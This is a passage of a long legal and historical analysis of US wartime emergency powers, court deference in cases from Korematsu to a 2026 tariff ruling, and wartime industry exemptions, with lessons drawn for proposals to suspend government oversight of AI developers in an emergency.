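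A judge in Portland vacated Yasui's conviction but made no findings about the government's wartime conduct, and Yasui died before he could complete his appeal. The government contested Hirabayashi's petition at a full hearing, where Ennis testified. Judge Voorhees vacated Hirabayashi's conviction for defying the exclusion order but let the curfew conviction stand, because he thought the Supreme Court would have upheld so light a restriction anyway.

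On appeal, government lawyers agreed that DeWitt had acted on racist views and had made no military judgment that time was short. They argued that the justices should have known this in 1943 and would probably have ruled the same way. Schroeder, writing for the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, rejected the argument in 1987. She wrote that the justices had seen little proof of DeWitt's prejudice beyond a newspaper clipping, and that most of it came from Hirabayashi's side. She added that the Solicitor General, whom the Court trusted, had told them there had been an emergency. She held that the truth would probably have affected their reasoning "profoundly and materially", and ordered the lower court to vacate both convictions.

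In May 2011 Neal Katyal, then acting Solicitor General, published a statement titled *Confession of Error* on the Justice Department's website. He wrote that Fahy had learned of Ringle's report but had not told the Court about it, and had also not told the Court that the FBI and the communications commission had discredited the stories of signalling.

### Did Fahy mislead the Court?

Fahy has defenders, including the lawyer Charles Sheehan, who called his conduct of the cases honourable in a 2014 article in the *American Journal of Legal History*. The record supports part of that view. The War Department hid the original report from the Justice Department as well as from the Court. When Ennis asked for a copy in 1943, he got forty pages torn from it, which he had to return. Fahy told the justices in May 1943 that the circumstances had left no time for loyalty hearings, and nothing suggests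 he knew that DeWitt had written otherwise a month before. Ringle was one officer, and his superiors had not adopted his memo as the navy's position. The printed footnote was weak, but it did limit how far the government relied on DeWitt.

These points do not excuse Fahy's handling of the signalling claims. He knew about the conflict because he had edited a footnote that reported it. Yet when the justices asked about the final footnote at the *Korematsu* hearing, he denied that it cast doubt on the military necessity of the removal. Frankfurter asked whether the order would have been lawful if the general had seen no danger and had used the war as cover for his own hostility. Fahy said it would not, but assured him that the report showed "nothing of the kind". An ordinary advocate may leave the other side to find the weak points in his case, but Fahy was asking the Court to accept facts without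 proof, and it was doing so largely because it trusted his office.

Another defence is that officials acted reasonably on what they feared in 1942, whatever historians have learned since. Douglas argued this in 1974, writing that the measures were easy to denounce in retrospect and that the people responsible for the nation's defence had been "planning for the worst". Some of the fear was certainly sincere. Stimson wrote in his diary on 10 February 1942 that the Japanese might well try to invade if they won control of the Pacific. Ennis recalled that when Stark briefed legislators, they told him to "go to hell", because the navy had been wrong about Pearl Harbor and they would not risk a similar attack on Los Angeles.

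The legislators had a point, because experts who have just missed one attack may well miss the next, and an elected politician is entitled to be more cautious than they are. But this argument supports trusting politicians' fears over military advice, and the Court said it was deferring to military judgment. Marshall, Stark and army intelligence had given their judgment, and it did not support the claim the justices accepted. Honest fear in 1942 also does not excuse the rewriting of a report in 1943.

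### What the justices already had

Kang objects that the rulings of the 1980s absolve the judiciary by portraying the Supreme Court justices as tricked by dishonest officials. He notes that Congress and the president later apologised for the removal, but the courts blamed the War and Justice Departments and never accepted their own share of the responsibility.

Kang argues that the justices had most of the suppressed evidence in another form. Ringle had published his conclusions anonymously in *Harper's Magazine* in October 1942, as "An Intelligence Officer", and Hirabayashi's lawyers cited the article. Several briefs quoted DeWitt's remark to a congressional committee that "a Jap is a Jap" and that there was no way to determine their loyalty, which was close to the reason he gave in his original report. Hirabayashi's lawyers also pointed to Hawaii. Hawaii was nearer to Japan, had been bombed,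 and had a population that was about a third Japanese by ancestry, yet the army had ordered no mass removal there. The government had argued that loyalty hearings would be "virtually worthless" without long investigation. The justices could read all this and still found an emergency, so Kang thinks a few more memos would not have changed their minds.

A federal appeals court in Washington came close to agreeing. *Korematsu Revisited*, by Eric Yamamoto (1986), who had been one of Korematsu's lawyers, describes its decision in a damages suit by former internees. The judges found that no professional intelligence analysis had supported a mass removal. But they suggested that the standard in *Korematsu* was so deferential that the justices might have upheld the exclusion even if they had seen the reports. The Supreme Court later vacated the appeals court's decision on jurisdictional grounds.

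Kang is persuasive about the curfew, where the vote was unanimous and five justices would have had to switch. He is less persuasive about the exclusion, where three justices dissented and two more votes would have reversed the result. Douglas and Rutledge had joined the majority reluctantly, and an official statement that the FBI contradicted DeWitt might have moved them even though an anonymous magazine article did not. Patel's view that nobody can know is the safest.

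The disagreement affects the remedy. Requiring officials to disclose contrary evidence might be enough if the justices were deceived, but if Kang is right, disclosure will achieve little unless the reviewer is also willing to act on it.

### Who could have told the Court?

Hindsight is an unfair standard for a reviewer in an emergency. A fairer one is whether the reviewer could have discovered the error at the time, and from whom. The government's claims do not all come out the same way:

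| Claim | Who knew otherwise | How a court could have found out |
|---|---|---|
| Officials could not quickly sort the loyal from the disloyal | Ringle, Ennis, Fahy | Call the author of the *Harper's* article as a witness |
| Residents signalled to enemy ships | The FBI, the communications commission, Burling, Ennis, Fahy | Ask the Justice Department why it relied on only part of DeWitt's report |
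| The army feared an invasion | Marshall, Stark, Clark, members of Congress, Ennis | Question Marshall or Stark in a closed hearing |
| DeWitt had no time for hearings | DeWitt, McCloy, Bendetsen | Question DeWitt under oath, or order the War Department to produce its drafts |

The Supreme Court does not normally hear witnesses, but it could have sent either case back to a trial judge who did. By late 1944 a few months' delay would have done the army little harm.

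Most of the errors could have been discovered, because people outside DeWitt's command knew facts that contradicted them and several of those people wanted to speak. The rewriting of the report was much harder to discover because everyone who knew about it had a reason to keep quiet. After June 1943, a judge would have needed either a candid answer from DeWitt or the one copy that had not been burned.

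The same question applies to an official who wants to suspend AI oversight. A regulator can ask who outside that official's chain of command has evidence about the danger, and whether they are free to share it. Incident reports are one source of this evidence, so an order suspending them would remove some of what is needed to judge whether the order was necessary.

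## Where did deference stop?

On the day it upheld Fred Korematsu's conviction, the Supreme Court also ordered the government to free a loyal citizen from one of its camps. Within eight years, Justice Black, who wrote *Korematsu*, had also written two opinions rejecting emergency measures, one of them during a war. Anyone who uses the wartime cases to justify suspending AI oversight has to account for these rulings too.

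### A loyal citizen in a camp

The army removed Mitsuye Endo, an American citizen, from Sacramento in May 1942, and she petitioned for habeas corpus that July. In August 1943 the War Relocation Authority, the civilian agency that ran the camps, cleared her as a candidate for release. She still had to apply for "indefinite leave". The agency granted this on conditions such as an approved job, and refused it where it thought local people were hostile. Endo did not apply, and she had been in custody for about two and a half years when the Court ruled.

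In *Ex parte Endo* (1944), the government conceded that Mitsuye Endo was loyal and that holding her no longer had any direct connection with preventing espionage or sabotage, but it argued that releasing people without supervision would send them into communities that did not want them. Justice Douglas replied that Roosevelt's order and the act of March 1942 aimed only to prevent espionage and sabotage, and that a loyal person "is by definition not a spy or a saboteur". He also noted that neither the order nor the act mentioned detention.

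Douglas could reach this result without contradicting a general. DeWitt wrote in his own report that military necessity required only moving people off the coast and dispersing them inland, and that the camps followed because the interior states would not accept uncontrolled migration. The army said in Korematsu's case that it could not tell who was loyal, but the government admitted in Endo's that it could. The ruling also put little burden on the executive, because the army had announced the end of the mass exclusion the day before. Nearly 80,000 people had still been in the camps that July.

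Justice Roberts agreed that Endo should go free but thought the reasoning evasive. The agency had published its leave rules in a handbook, and Congress had funded it after hearing how the programme worked. Roberts wrote that to pretend junior officials had exceeded their authority was "to hide one's head in the sand", and he would have held the detention unconstitutional. The majority ruled only on what the order and the act allowed, which left open whether Congress could authorise such detention in plainer words.

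### Military courts in Hawaii

The case for emergency rule was stronger in Hawaii than in California. The governor declared martial law on the day of the Pearl Harbor attack, and the army closed the courts the next day. It tried civilians in military tribunals that did not have to follow the ordinary rules of evidence and could impose the death penalty. In August 1943 the army forbade judges to accept habeas corpus petitions.

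Two civilians convicted by military tribunals in Hawaii took their cases to the Supreme Court. Military police arrested White, a Honolulu stockbroker, for embezzlement in August 1942. Within five days of his arrest, a tribunal refused his lawyer time to prepare and sentenced him to five years in prison. Duncan, a shipfitter at the navy yard, got six months for a brawl with two marine sentries in February 1944, more than two years after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

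The federal trial judge in Hawaii heard evidence on military necessity, which no court had done in the curfew and exclusion cases. Admiral Chester Nimitz and the commanding general testified about the danger of raids, and the governor and Hawaii's chief justice testified that civilian courts could have tried such cases. The judge found that only the army's orders had kept the courts from working. He ordered both men's release while the Pacific war was still going on, but an appeals court reversed him.

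The Supreme Court sided with the trial judge by six votes to two in *Duncan v. Kahanamoku* (1946). Justice Black's opinion rested on a 1900 statute that let the governor declare "martial law" but did not define the term. Because troops had usually helped civil authorities in American history, he concluded that Congress had not meant to let the army replace the courts. He therefore did not decide whether the Constitution would have allowed the army to do so.

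Chief Justice Stone agreed with the result. He accepted that Hawaii had been in danger, but pointed out that the army had let bars reopen by February 1942, and he thought a jury trial was no more dangerous than a crowded bar. Stone had written the curfew opinion and cited it here for the executive's broad discretion, but he added that "executive action is not proof of its own necessity".

Justice Burton, joined by Frankfurter, asked in dissent whether the Court would have freed the two men at the time of their trials, while the war was being fought. He thought that doing so would have been wrong and that the Court might have struggled to enforce the order. His dissent is a fair warning against treating *Duncan* as an example of judicial courage, since the Court ruled months after the war ended. But the federal trial judge in Hawaii had ordered the men freed during the war.

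### The steel mills

In the spring of 1952, while American troops were fighting in Korea, the steelworkers' union called a national strike for 9 April. President Truman believed a stoppage would endanger the troops, so a few hours before the strike was due he ordered the Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Congress had created other procedures for such a crisis, including one for seizing property, but the government's lawyers dismissed that one as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". In 1947 Congress had also rejected a proposal to let the government seize plants to stop strikes.

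The Court ruled six to three against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), 55 days after he ordered the seizure of the steel mills. The case is useful evidence on the speed premise because the justices settled a major wartime dispute that quickly, and an appeals court let the government keep the mills while they considered it.

Black wrote that the president's power had to come from a statute or the Constitution, and he found it in neither. The government relied on cases about commanders engaged in day-to-day fighting. Black answered that keeping labour disputes from stopping production was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities".

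Black never said that he had been wrong in *Korematsu*, and in an interview published after his death in 1971 he said he would do the same again. In his view, the executive was claiming a different kind of power in the later cases. He was willing to let it run a war, but not to let it take the place of the courts or the legislature. In *Duncan* he distinguished curfews and blackouts, which were orders about military functions, from the army's takeover of the whole government in Hawaii. He also noted that ordinary courts had tried people who broke the army's orders on the mainland. Congress had backed DeWitt's orders with criminal penalties, but it had never clearly authorised the tribunals in Hawaii and had refused to authorise seizures like Truman's.

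One of his distinctions is weak. He wrote that the danger in Hawaii had not been imminent enough for the army to make civilians evacuate. This measures the danger by the army's reaction, so a commander who reacts more drastically gets more deference. By this standard California, where the army did force civilians to leave, was in greater danger than Hawaii, which the Japanese had bombed.

### Jackson's three categories

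Justice Jackson joined Black's opinion but also wrote his own, which the Robert H. Jackson Center calls the most influential part of the case. As Roosevelt's attorney general, he had defended the seizure of an aircraft plant in 1941, and Truman's lawyers now cited that seizure as a precedent. Jackson distinguished the 1941 seizure from Truman's and declined to be bound by his earlier advocacy.

Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, argued that a president's power rises and falls with what Congress has done. He described three situations:

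1. **Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication.** The president has his own powers and everything Congress can delegate, and a challenger faces a heavy burden. One of Jackson's examples was the curfew in *Hirabayashi*.
2. **Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** The president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result depends more on events than on legal theory. Jackson's example was Abraham Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus in the Civil War. The Constitution does not say who may suspend it, and Congress ratified Lincoln's action in 1863.
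3. **The act conflicts with what Congress wants.** The president's power is "at its lowest ebb", because he has only his own constitutional powers minus any that Congress holds over the subject. Jackson put the steel seizure here, since Congress had provided other procedures and Truman had used none of them.

Suppose Congress required AI developers to report serious incidents. If the law let the president waive the duty in a declared emergency, a waiver would have the strongest legal support, and a challenger would have to show that it exceeded the law's terms or that the law was unconstitutional. If the law did not mention emergencies, lawyers would argue over whether Congress had left the question open or had meant the duty to apply at all times. If Congress had considered a waiver and voted it down, the president's legal position would be weakest, as Truman's was in the steel seizure case.

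Jackson also doubted that presidents needed an unwritten emergency power. In 1939 the attorney general had listed 99 statutes that gave the executive extra powers in war or emergency, so Congress was evidently willing to grant them. Jackson suspected that the framers of the Constitution had feared emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". In Germany after the First World War, the president could suspend basic rights without parliament's agreement. Governments used this power more than 250 times in thirteen years before Hitler used it to end those rights. Britain also governed through sweeping emergency powers in both world wars, but Parliament granted them and could dismiss the ministers who used them. Jackson concluded that such powers are compatible with free government only when someone other than the executive controls them.

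The steel ruling left open whether a president would have wider power in a graver emergency. According to an encyclopedia entry on *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, Burton gave no opinion on a president facing an imminent invasion or attack, and Justice Clark accepted that the president had extensive power in a grave emergency. Including the three dissenters, five justices had not ruled out a wider power. A president who suspended a testing rule during a cyberattack on the power grid could cite those reservations. They would help much less if the reason for the suspension was a long technological race with another country.

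### After September 11

In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the Court considered Yaser Hamdi, an American citizen whom the military had held without charge since his capture in Afghanistan in 2001. The government's evidence was a short statement by a Defense Department official who had not witnessed the capture. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for four justices, found that Congress had authorised such detention when it approved the use of force after the September 11 attacks. Even so, she wrote, "a state of war is not a blank check for the President". Hamdi was entitled to know the grounds for his detention and to contest them before a neutral decision-maker.

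O'Connor's opinion would have let the government use hearsay and presumed its evidence correct unless Hamdi rebutted it. The opinion accepts part of the information premise, because it gives the executive easier rules of proof but still requires it to show its evidence. Only Justice Clarence Thomas accepted the government's position in full. Within four months of the decision, the government sent Hamdi to Saudi Arabia without giving him the hearing.

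The Court was far more deferential in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), when it voted five to four to uphold President Trump's restrictions on entry from several countries, most of them Muslim-majority. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared the ruling to *Korematsu*. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that *Korematsu* was "gravely wrong the day it was decided" and had no place in law. But he thought it irrelevant, because forcing citizens into camps on the basis of race was nothing like a neutral policy on admitting foreigners.

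In *Trump v. Hawaii*, Roberts asked only whether the restrictions had a plausible connection to national security. The government kept the report supporting them secret, and Sotomayor objected that it was just 17 pages long for a worldwide review. The Court condemned the result in *Korematsu* but again accepted a security finding without seeing the report behind it. A lawyer defending a suspension of AI rules could no longer rely on *Korematsu*, but could cite *Trump v. Hawaii* for the same deference. Opponents would reply that the case concerned immigration, where Congress has given presidents unusually wide discretion.

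### The tariff ruling

The most recent test of deference began in 2025, when Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The act lets a president "regulate" importation in an emergency. The Daily Signal's *A Legal Analysis of the Supreme Court's Tariff Ruling* reports that the government treated the dispute as one about foreign affairs and national emergencies, and cited President Nixon's temporary tariffs of the early 1970s as a precedent.

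The Court rejected the tariffs by six votes to three on 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. All six justices in the majority agreed that the act does not authorise tariffs. According to the law firm Dorsey, Roberts reasoned that a tariff is a tax, that the Constitution gives the president no power to tax, and that other statutes let agencies regulate things without taxing them. He also reasoned that Congress would have granted such a power clearly and with limits. On this reading, the majority did not need to decide whether trade deficits were an emergency.

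Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. Reason (2026) quotes him as writing that the doctrine has "no exception" for emergency statutes. Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part, so it does not bind other courts. The binding part is still a problem for a president suspending AI rules under a broadly worded emergency law, because it shows that judges may read a general word like "regulate" narrowly even in a declared emergency.

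The challengers' win did not immediately undo the effects of the tariffs. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) reports that the government collected more than $200 billion while the tariffs were in force. The court gave no guidance on refunds, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Media Roundup*.

### Counting the wartime cases

Famous cases are a poor guide to how courts usually behave, because people remember the extreme ones. *The Supreme Court During Crisis* (Epstein, Ho and colleagues, 2005) covers all of the Court's civil rights and liberties decisions over six decades. Their summary, *The Effect of War on the Supreme Court*, gives the total as 3,344 cases from the 1941 to 2001 terms. The Court decided 23 per cent of them during a war, but only 62 cases, such as disputes over the draft or wartime relocation, arose directly from one.

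Because wartime cases may differ from peacetime ones in ways that have nothing to do with war, the researchers matched cases that were alike in the Court's ideological balance, the lower court's ruling, the importance of the case and the year. Among cases unrelated to war, people who claimed a violation of their rights were about ten percentage points less likely to win during a war, a large drop given that such claimants had won about 49 per cent of the time since 1953. The effect was consistent during the Second World War and small during Vietnam. Levey (2013) found a similar shift after September 11 that lasted only two terms.

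For cases that arose from a war, however, Epstein and colleagues detected no difference between those the Court decided during the war and those it decided afterwards. They suggest that in such cases the justices stop weighing liberty against security and instead ask whether Congress and the president followed the proper process, as Issacharoff and Pildes had argued.

Judges may still defer in war cases. The comparison would show no difference if they deferred just as much after a war as during it, and sixty-two cases may be too few to reveal a real effect. The study counts wins and losses, so it gives *Korematsu* no more weight than a minor draft case and does not distinguish a ruling that tested the army's evidence from one that took it on trust. The summary also mentions the internment in *Korematsu* when it describes the effect on unrelated cases, although its definition of war-related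 cases includes wartime relocation.

The better-supported finding is that war affects how courts decide cases unrelated to it. If a declared AI emergency had the same effect, people could find it harder to win rights claims that don't involve AI.

### When judges refused

| Ruling | Was the emergency over? | What the Court found about Congress | Whom the measure governed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
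| *Korematsu* (1944) | No | It had authorised exclusion | Civilians at home | Upheld |
| *Endo* (1944) | No, but the exclusion was ending | It had not authorised holding loyal citizens | Civilians at home | Release ordered |
| *Duncan* (1946) | Yes | It had not authorised replacing the courts | Civilians in Hawaii | Unlawful |
| *Youngstown* (1952) | No | It had not authorised the seizure | Companies at home | Unlawful |
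| *Hamdi* (2004) | No | It had authorised detention | A citizen captured abroad | Hearing required |
| *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) | No declared emergency at issue | It had given the president wide power over entry | Foreigners seeking entry | Upheld |
| *Learning Resources* (2026) | No | It had not authorised tariffs | Importers at home | Unlawful |

Statutory backing is the explanation that best fits these results. The executive lost every case in which the Court found that Congress had not authorised the measure, and *Hamdi* is the only case in which it had authorisation and still lost in part. But the pattern predicts less than it seems to, because judges decide what a statute authorises. As Roberts complained in *Endo*, they can rule that authorisation is missing when they would rather not confront the executive directly.

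Timing matters less than Burton's dissent implies. The Court ruled against Truman while troops were fighting in Korea and against Trump while his declared emergencies were in force. But none of these rulings stopped a measure in the first weeks after an attack. A suspension of AI oversight announced days after a serious incident might last for months before the Supreme Court examined it.

Jackson would have given the president the widest latitude when he used the armed forces against the outside world, but not when he turned that power on a lawful labour dispute at home. The cases mostly follow this distinction, and the Court has disowned the main exception, *Korematsu*. An order for a military unit to use an untested model against an enemy would be close to the president's power of command. An order excusing every AI company from reporting its failures would govern civilian industry at home,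 where the president has most needed Congress's support.

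## Has an emergency ever lifted rules from industry?

The US government has at times postponed, bypassed or waived rules for industry in the name of defence. These cases are closer precedents for an emergency AI exemption than *Korematsu*, which upheld restrictions on people, because the exemption would free companies from rules that protect other people.

### The antitrust suits of 1942

Antitrust law forbids companies from fixing prices or otherwise agreeing not to compete. When the United States began to rearm in 1940, Thurman Arnold, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was suing many of the companies that would have to supply the army and navy. Defence officials complained that the suits took up managers' and engineers' time, and that manufacturers were afraid to coordinate production even when the government asked them to.

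Arnold (1941), in *The Antitrust Laws in the Present Emergency*, a speech to California lawyers, argued instead that defence required ever greater production and that the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, was the government's chief tool for removing restraints on output. If he was right, suspending enforcement would have harmed the war effort.

At first the two sides compromised informally. TIME's *Thurman's Kampf* reports that Arnold paused a suit against 22 oil companies over their pipelines until the Defense Commission could advise him whether the suit endangered defence. He promised only to give the commission's opinion weight. TIME also reported that Attorney General Robert Jackson went further in 1941, announcing that his department would not prosecute industry committees approved by the defence production office.

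The Justice, War and Navy Departments set out a formal arrangement for suspending antitrust cases in a memorandum to the president in March 1942. Roosevelt accepted it on conditions in *Statement Approving the Suspension of Anti-Trust Proceedings During the War*. Before a case could be suspended, the secretary of war or of the navy had to study it with the attorney general and be satisfied that pursuing it would jeopardise the war effort "at this time". Cases of actual fraud on the government would go ahead without delay. The departments would publish each decision, except for details that might help the enemy, and would make sure that no deadline for prosecution expired in the meantime. Roosevelt did not want companies to use the war "as a means of avoiding just penalties".

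The departments that wanted the weapons therefore made the decisive judgment, and they had an obvious reason to find that a suit would hinder production. But the procedure was much stricter than the one for the exclusion orders. DeWitt made one finding about a whole population, whereas the secretaries had to make a separate finding about each suit, in consultation with the official who would otherwise prosecute it.

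In June of that year, Congress passed a law that let the chairman of the War Production Board exempt particular conduct from antitrust law by certifying, after consulting the attorney general, that it was necessary for the war. A second law, passed in October, paused the limitation period for antitrust offences, initially until June 1945, so that prosecutors could still bring postponed cases after the war.

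Some of the suits resumed after the war. Prosecutors had charged General Electric before Pearl Harbor over the price of tungsten carbide, a very hard material used in cutting tools. The case went to trial in 1947, and a judge convicted the company in 1948. The government's broad suit against the major oil companies, filed in 1940, was inactive during the war, and the Justice Department dropped it in 1951 without a trial. Postponing a suit preserved the government's right to go to court but did not guarantee that officials would still want to pursue the case ten years later.

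An AI regulator could copy this arrangement by delaying a penalty, or even the deadline for an incident report, while keeping the duty in force. The arrangement is less suited to safety tests required before release. A court can try an old price-fixing case much as it would a new one, but a test held after an AI model's release comes too late to prevent any harm the model has already done.

### The Truman Committee

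While the Justice Department was postponing suits, the Senate was investigating many of the same industries. Congress had hurriedly appropriated more than $10 billion for defence, and Senator Harry Truman of Missouri had heard stories of mismanagement. He made a 10,000-mile tour of military bases and found that contractors received a fixed profit however inefficient they were. According to the U.S. Senate Historical Office, the Senate voted unanimously on 1 March 1941 to create a special committee under him. *The Truman Committee* recounts that senior military officers opposed the idea.

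Many of the committee's investigations began with letters from workers in the war programme who had seen something go wrong. Each senator took the subjects he knew best. The committee questioned executives, union leaders and officials, and published reports with recommendations. It could not cancel a contract or stop a production line. It also stayed out of military strategy, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center's *Fighting Waste*.

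The committee found dangerous failures as well as waste. According to the Levin Center, which studies legislative oversight, Carnegie-Illinois sold faulty steel for shipbuilding with falsified quality reports, and defective Curtiss-Wright aircraft engines led to the deaths of student pilots. The committee also found that Standard Oil and the aluminium producer Alcoa had slowed the development of substitutes for critical materials or created artificial shortages. This supported Arnold's argument that some restraints on competition also restrained war production.

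The engine case shows how the army reacted to outside scrutiny. An earlier army report by General Knudsen had played down the allegations. In July 1943 the committee dismissed his conclusion as wishful thinking, because he had inspected only after someone alerted the company to the worst failures. TIME's *Truman v. a Giant* reported that the committee also accused air force officers of trying to intimidate witnesses and of making misstatements under oath. The company denied knowingly selling defective parts. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, then played down the committee's report and said that vigorous remedies had followed Knudsen's investigation. The Justice Department sued the manufacturer and eight of its officers that week.

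There is little evidence that all this slowed the war effort. American factories built about 96,000 aircraft in 1944, a national record, in the committee's fourth year. Nobody can know how many they would have built without the committee, and the popular estimate that it saved $10 billion to $15 billion is just as hard to check. Executives and officers certainly spent time answering its questions. But the army also lost time, as well as lives, to defective engines, and the officers who should have caught the defects were under pressure to deliver.

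The Truman Committee is a precedent for continuing audits, investigations and incident reporting during an emergency, since it worked from reports of failure and left production decisions to others. It is weaker evidence about licensing, because factories did not need its approval before shipping engines.

Truman also accepted one exception. In June 1943 his investigators were asking about Hanford, an enormous construction project in Washington State where the army was building reactors to make plutonium for the atomic bomb. Secretary of War Stimson telephoned Truman to say that the project was part of a secret programme that only a handful of people understood, and Truman agreed at once to drop the inquiry.

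### Who checked the atomic plants?

The US Army ran the atomic bomb programme from 1942 to 1946 with money that most members of Congress did not know they were voting for. The chemical company DuPont built and operated the Hanford plutonium plant for a fee of one dollar, and the government agreed to cover its liabilities. There were few radiation rules to suspend, and secrecy kept out anyone who might have written some, so the industry grew up without outside review rather than being exempted from it.

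That situation outlasted the war. In 1947 a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the weapons plants and set the safety standards for its own operations. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and told the commission to both regulate and promote the industry. Critics argued that an agency responsible for the industry's growth would be slow to find it dangerous. In 1974, 29 years after the end of the war that had justified the secrecy, Congress abolished the commission and gave its regulatory work to a separate agency.

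Hanford released roughly 700,000 curies of radioactive iodine into the air between 1944 and the early 1950s. Radioactive iodine settles on pasture, passes into cows' milk and collects in the thyroid gland, especially in children. Most of the iodine escaped in the first few years, when the plant was processing fuel quickly and had no effective filters. In December 1949 operators released about 8,000 curies on purpose by processing fuel that had cooled for about 16 days rather than the usual three months or more. They wanted to practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants from the air. People living downwind learned of the test in 1986, when the government released thousands of pages of documents.

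The programme also experimented on people. Between 1945 and 1947 doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body excretes it, mostly without telling them what it was. An advisory committee appointed by President Bill Clinton in 1994 reported the next year that the government had sponsored several thousand human radiation experiments between 1944 and 1974. Most used small doses that were unlikely to cause lasting harm, but many went ahead without adequate consent. The committee also examined uranium mining, where officials knew that better ventilation would reduce the danger from radon gas but did not require it, and at least several hundred miners died of lung cancer.

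The committee's findings about secrecy matter most for the information premise. Some of the secrecy protected real military information, but officials also kept experiments secret to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits. In 1947 one official ordered that documents about human experiments stay classified if they might upset the public or lead to legal claims. An outsider who accepts that the executive cannot share its information has no way to tell which kind of secret it is keeping.

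The plant's own managers did not have to be the only people measuring the iodine at Hanford, because a few cleared scientists from outside the programme could have measured it without breaking secrecy. Defenders of the programme can fairly say that the United States was racing Germany, that secrecy was essential in 1943, and that a public hearing would have told the enemy what the plant was for.

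### Immunity for following orders

Congress wrote parts of the wartime bargain with industry into the Defense Production Act of 1950, passed for the Korean War. The act lets the president require companies to fill government orders before other customers' orders. A company that obeys may have to break existing contracts, so the law provides that nobody owes damages or penalties for an act or omission that results from complying with an order under it, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

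This protection did not cover the settlement paid by the makers of Agent Orange. The government had used the act to make them produce the herbicide for the Vietnam War. When veterans sued, the companies settled for $180 million and asked the government to reimburse them. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled against the companies, reasoning that giving a company a defence in court is different from promising to pay if it settles.

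Another section, which continues the idea of the wartime certificates, lets competitors make a voluntary agreement to meet a defence need. Anyone who follows the agreement's terms has a defence if sued under antitrust law. Before it takes effect, the attorney general must find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Officials also monitor the meetings. In June 2026 President Trump told the defence secretary to seek such agreements to rebuild depleted weapons stocks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Taps Defense Act to Boost Stockpiles Worn by Iran War* (2026). Rival AI developers might use such an agreement to pool information about an attack.

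Neither section allows a president to suspend a safety rule. Suppose the government ordered a developer to deliver a model immediately, and the developer could obey only by skipping a test that state law required. The developer could argue that the act protected it from a penalty. It would have a much weaker argument for failing to report an incident, because it could deliver the model early and still file the report.

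Presidents have so far used the Defense Production Act to impose duties on AI developers. In 2023 President Joe Biden used its information-gathering powers to make developers report on their most powerful models and their safety tests. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, objected that Congress meant the act for producing and stockpiling goods, and that Biden had stretched it into a power to regulate. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In 2026 the government threatened to use the act on the AI developer Anthropic, which would also have imposed an obligation.

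The act may have partly lapsed. Most of its powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, but the Congressional Research Service (2026) lists the sections on liability and voluntary agreements among the few with no expiry date. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) does not mention the act among the measures that Congress extended in its September stopgap funding law. EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026) reported that Trump nevertheless invoked it on 22 October to expand petroleum capacity. If the power to give orders has lapsed, the government cannot issue valid new ones, but the liability section still protects companies that obeyed earlier orders.

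The history of the Defense Production Act suggests that a sunset, a date on which a measure ends unless it is renewed, may not end emergency powers. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950. When the act lapsed in October 1990, as the United States prepared for war with Iraq, President George H. W. Bush replicated some of its provisions by executive order. Still, the renewals have made Congress reconsider the act's terms. In 1953 it let four of the original titles expire, including the powers to requisition property and control wages and prices. A bill that a House committee approved by 41 votes to none in April 2026 would limit the power to prioritise orders to declared emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). At present the president needs only to find that the material is scarce and essential to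 defence, and that the government cannot otherwise get it without seriously disrupting the civilian market.

### The clean-air exemptions of 2025

The Clean Air Act lets a president lift a rule more directly. The president may exempt an industrial site from limits on hazardous air pollutants for up to two years, and may renew the exemption, after finding that the technology to meet the limit is not available and that the exemption is in the national security interests of the United States. The clause does not require a declared emergency, and no president used it until April 2025.

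In March 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to ask for exemptions by email. Olalde (2026) obtained about 3,000 pages of the correspondence and reported in *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation's Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules* that the agency itself said its air quality experts had no meaningful role in the decisions. By October 2026 Trump had exempted 202 sites, according to *How Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass* (Lipton and Joselow, 2026). The sites include chemical plants, a copper smelter and every American plant that makes coke, the fuel used in steelmaking.

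The first proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Regulatory Relief for Certain Stationary Sources To Promote American Energy* (2025), covered 68 coal-fired power stations, about a third of the industry. In it, Trump found that the equipment needed to meet a 2024 rule did not exist "in a commercially viable form". He reasoned that the rule could therefore force many stations to close, leaving the country short of electricity and more dependent on foreign energy. The stations still had to meet the older, looser limits. Trump signed the exemption in April 2025, but it begins in July 2027, so a lack of time for review could not have justified it.

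In the proclamation granting this exemption, Trump mentioned "electricity demand shortages" but not AI or data centres. On the same day, he signed a separate order promoting coal. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Reinvigorates America's Beautiful Clean Coal Industry* (2025), called coal critical to meeting the growth in electricity demand from new factories and AI data centres. AI's electricity use was therefore part of the public case for his coal policy, but not part of the legal finding that lifted the rule.

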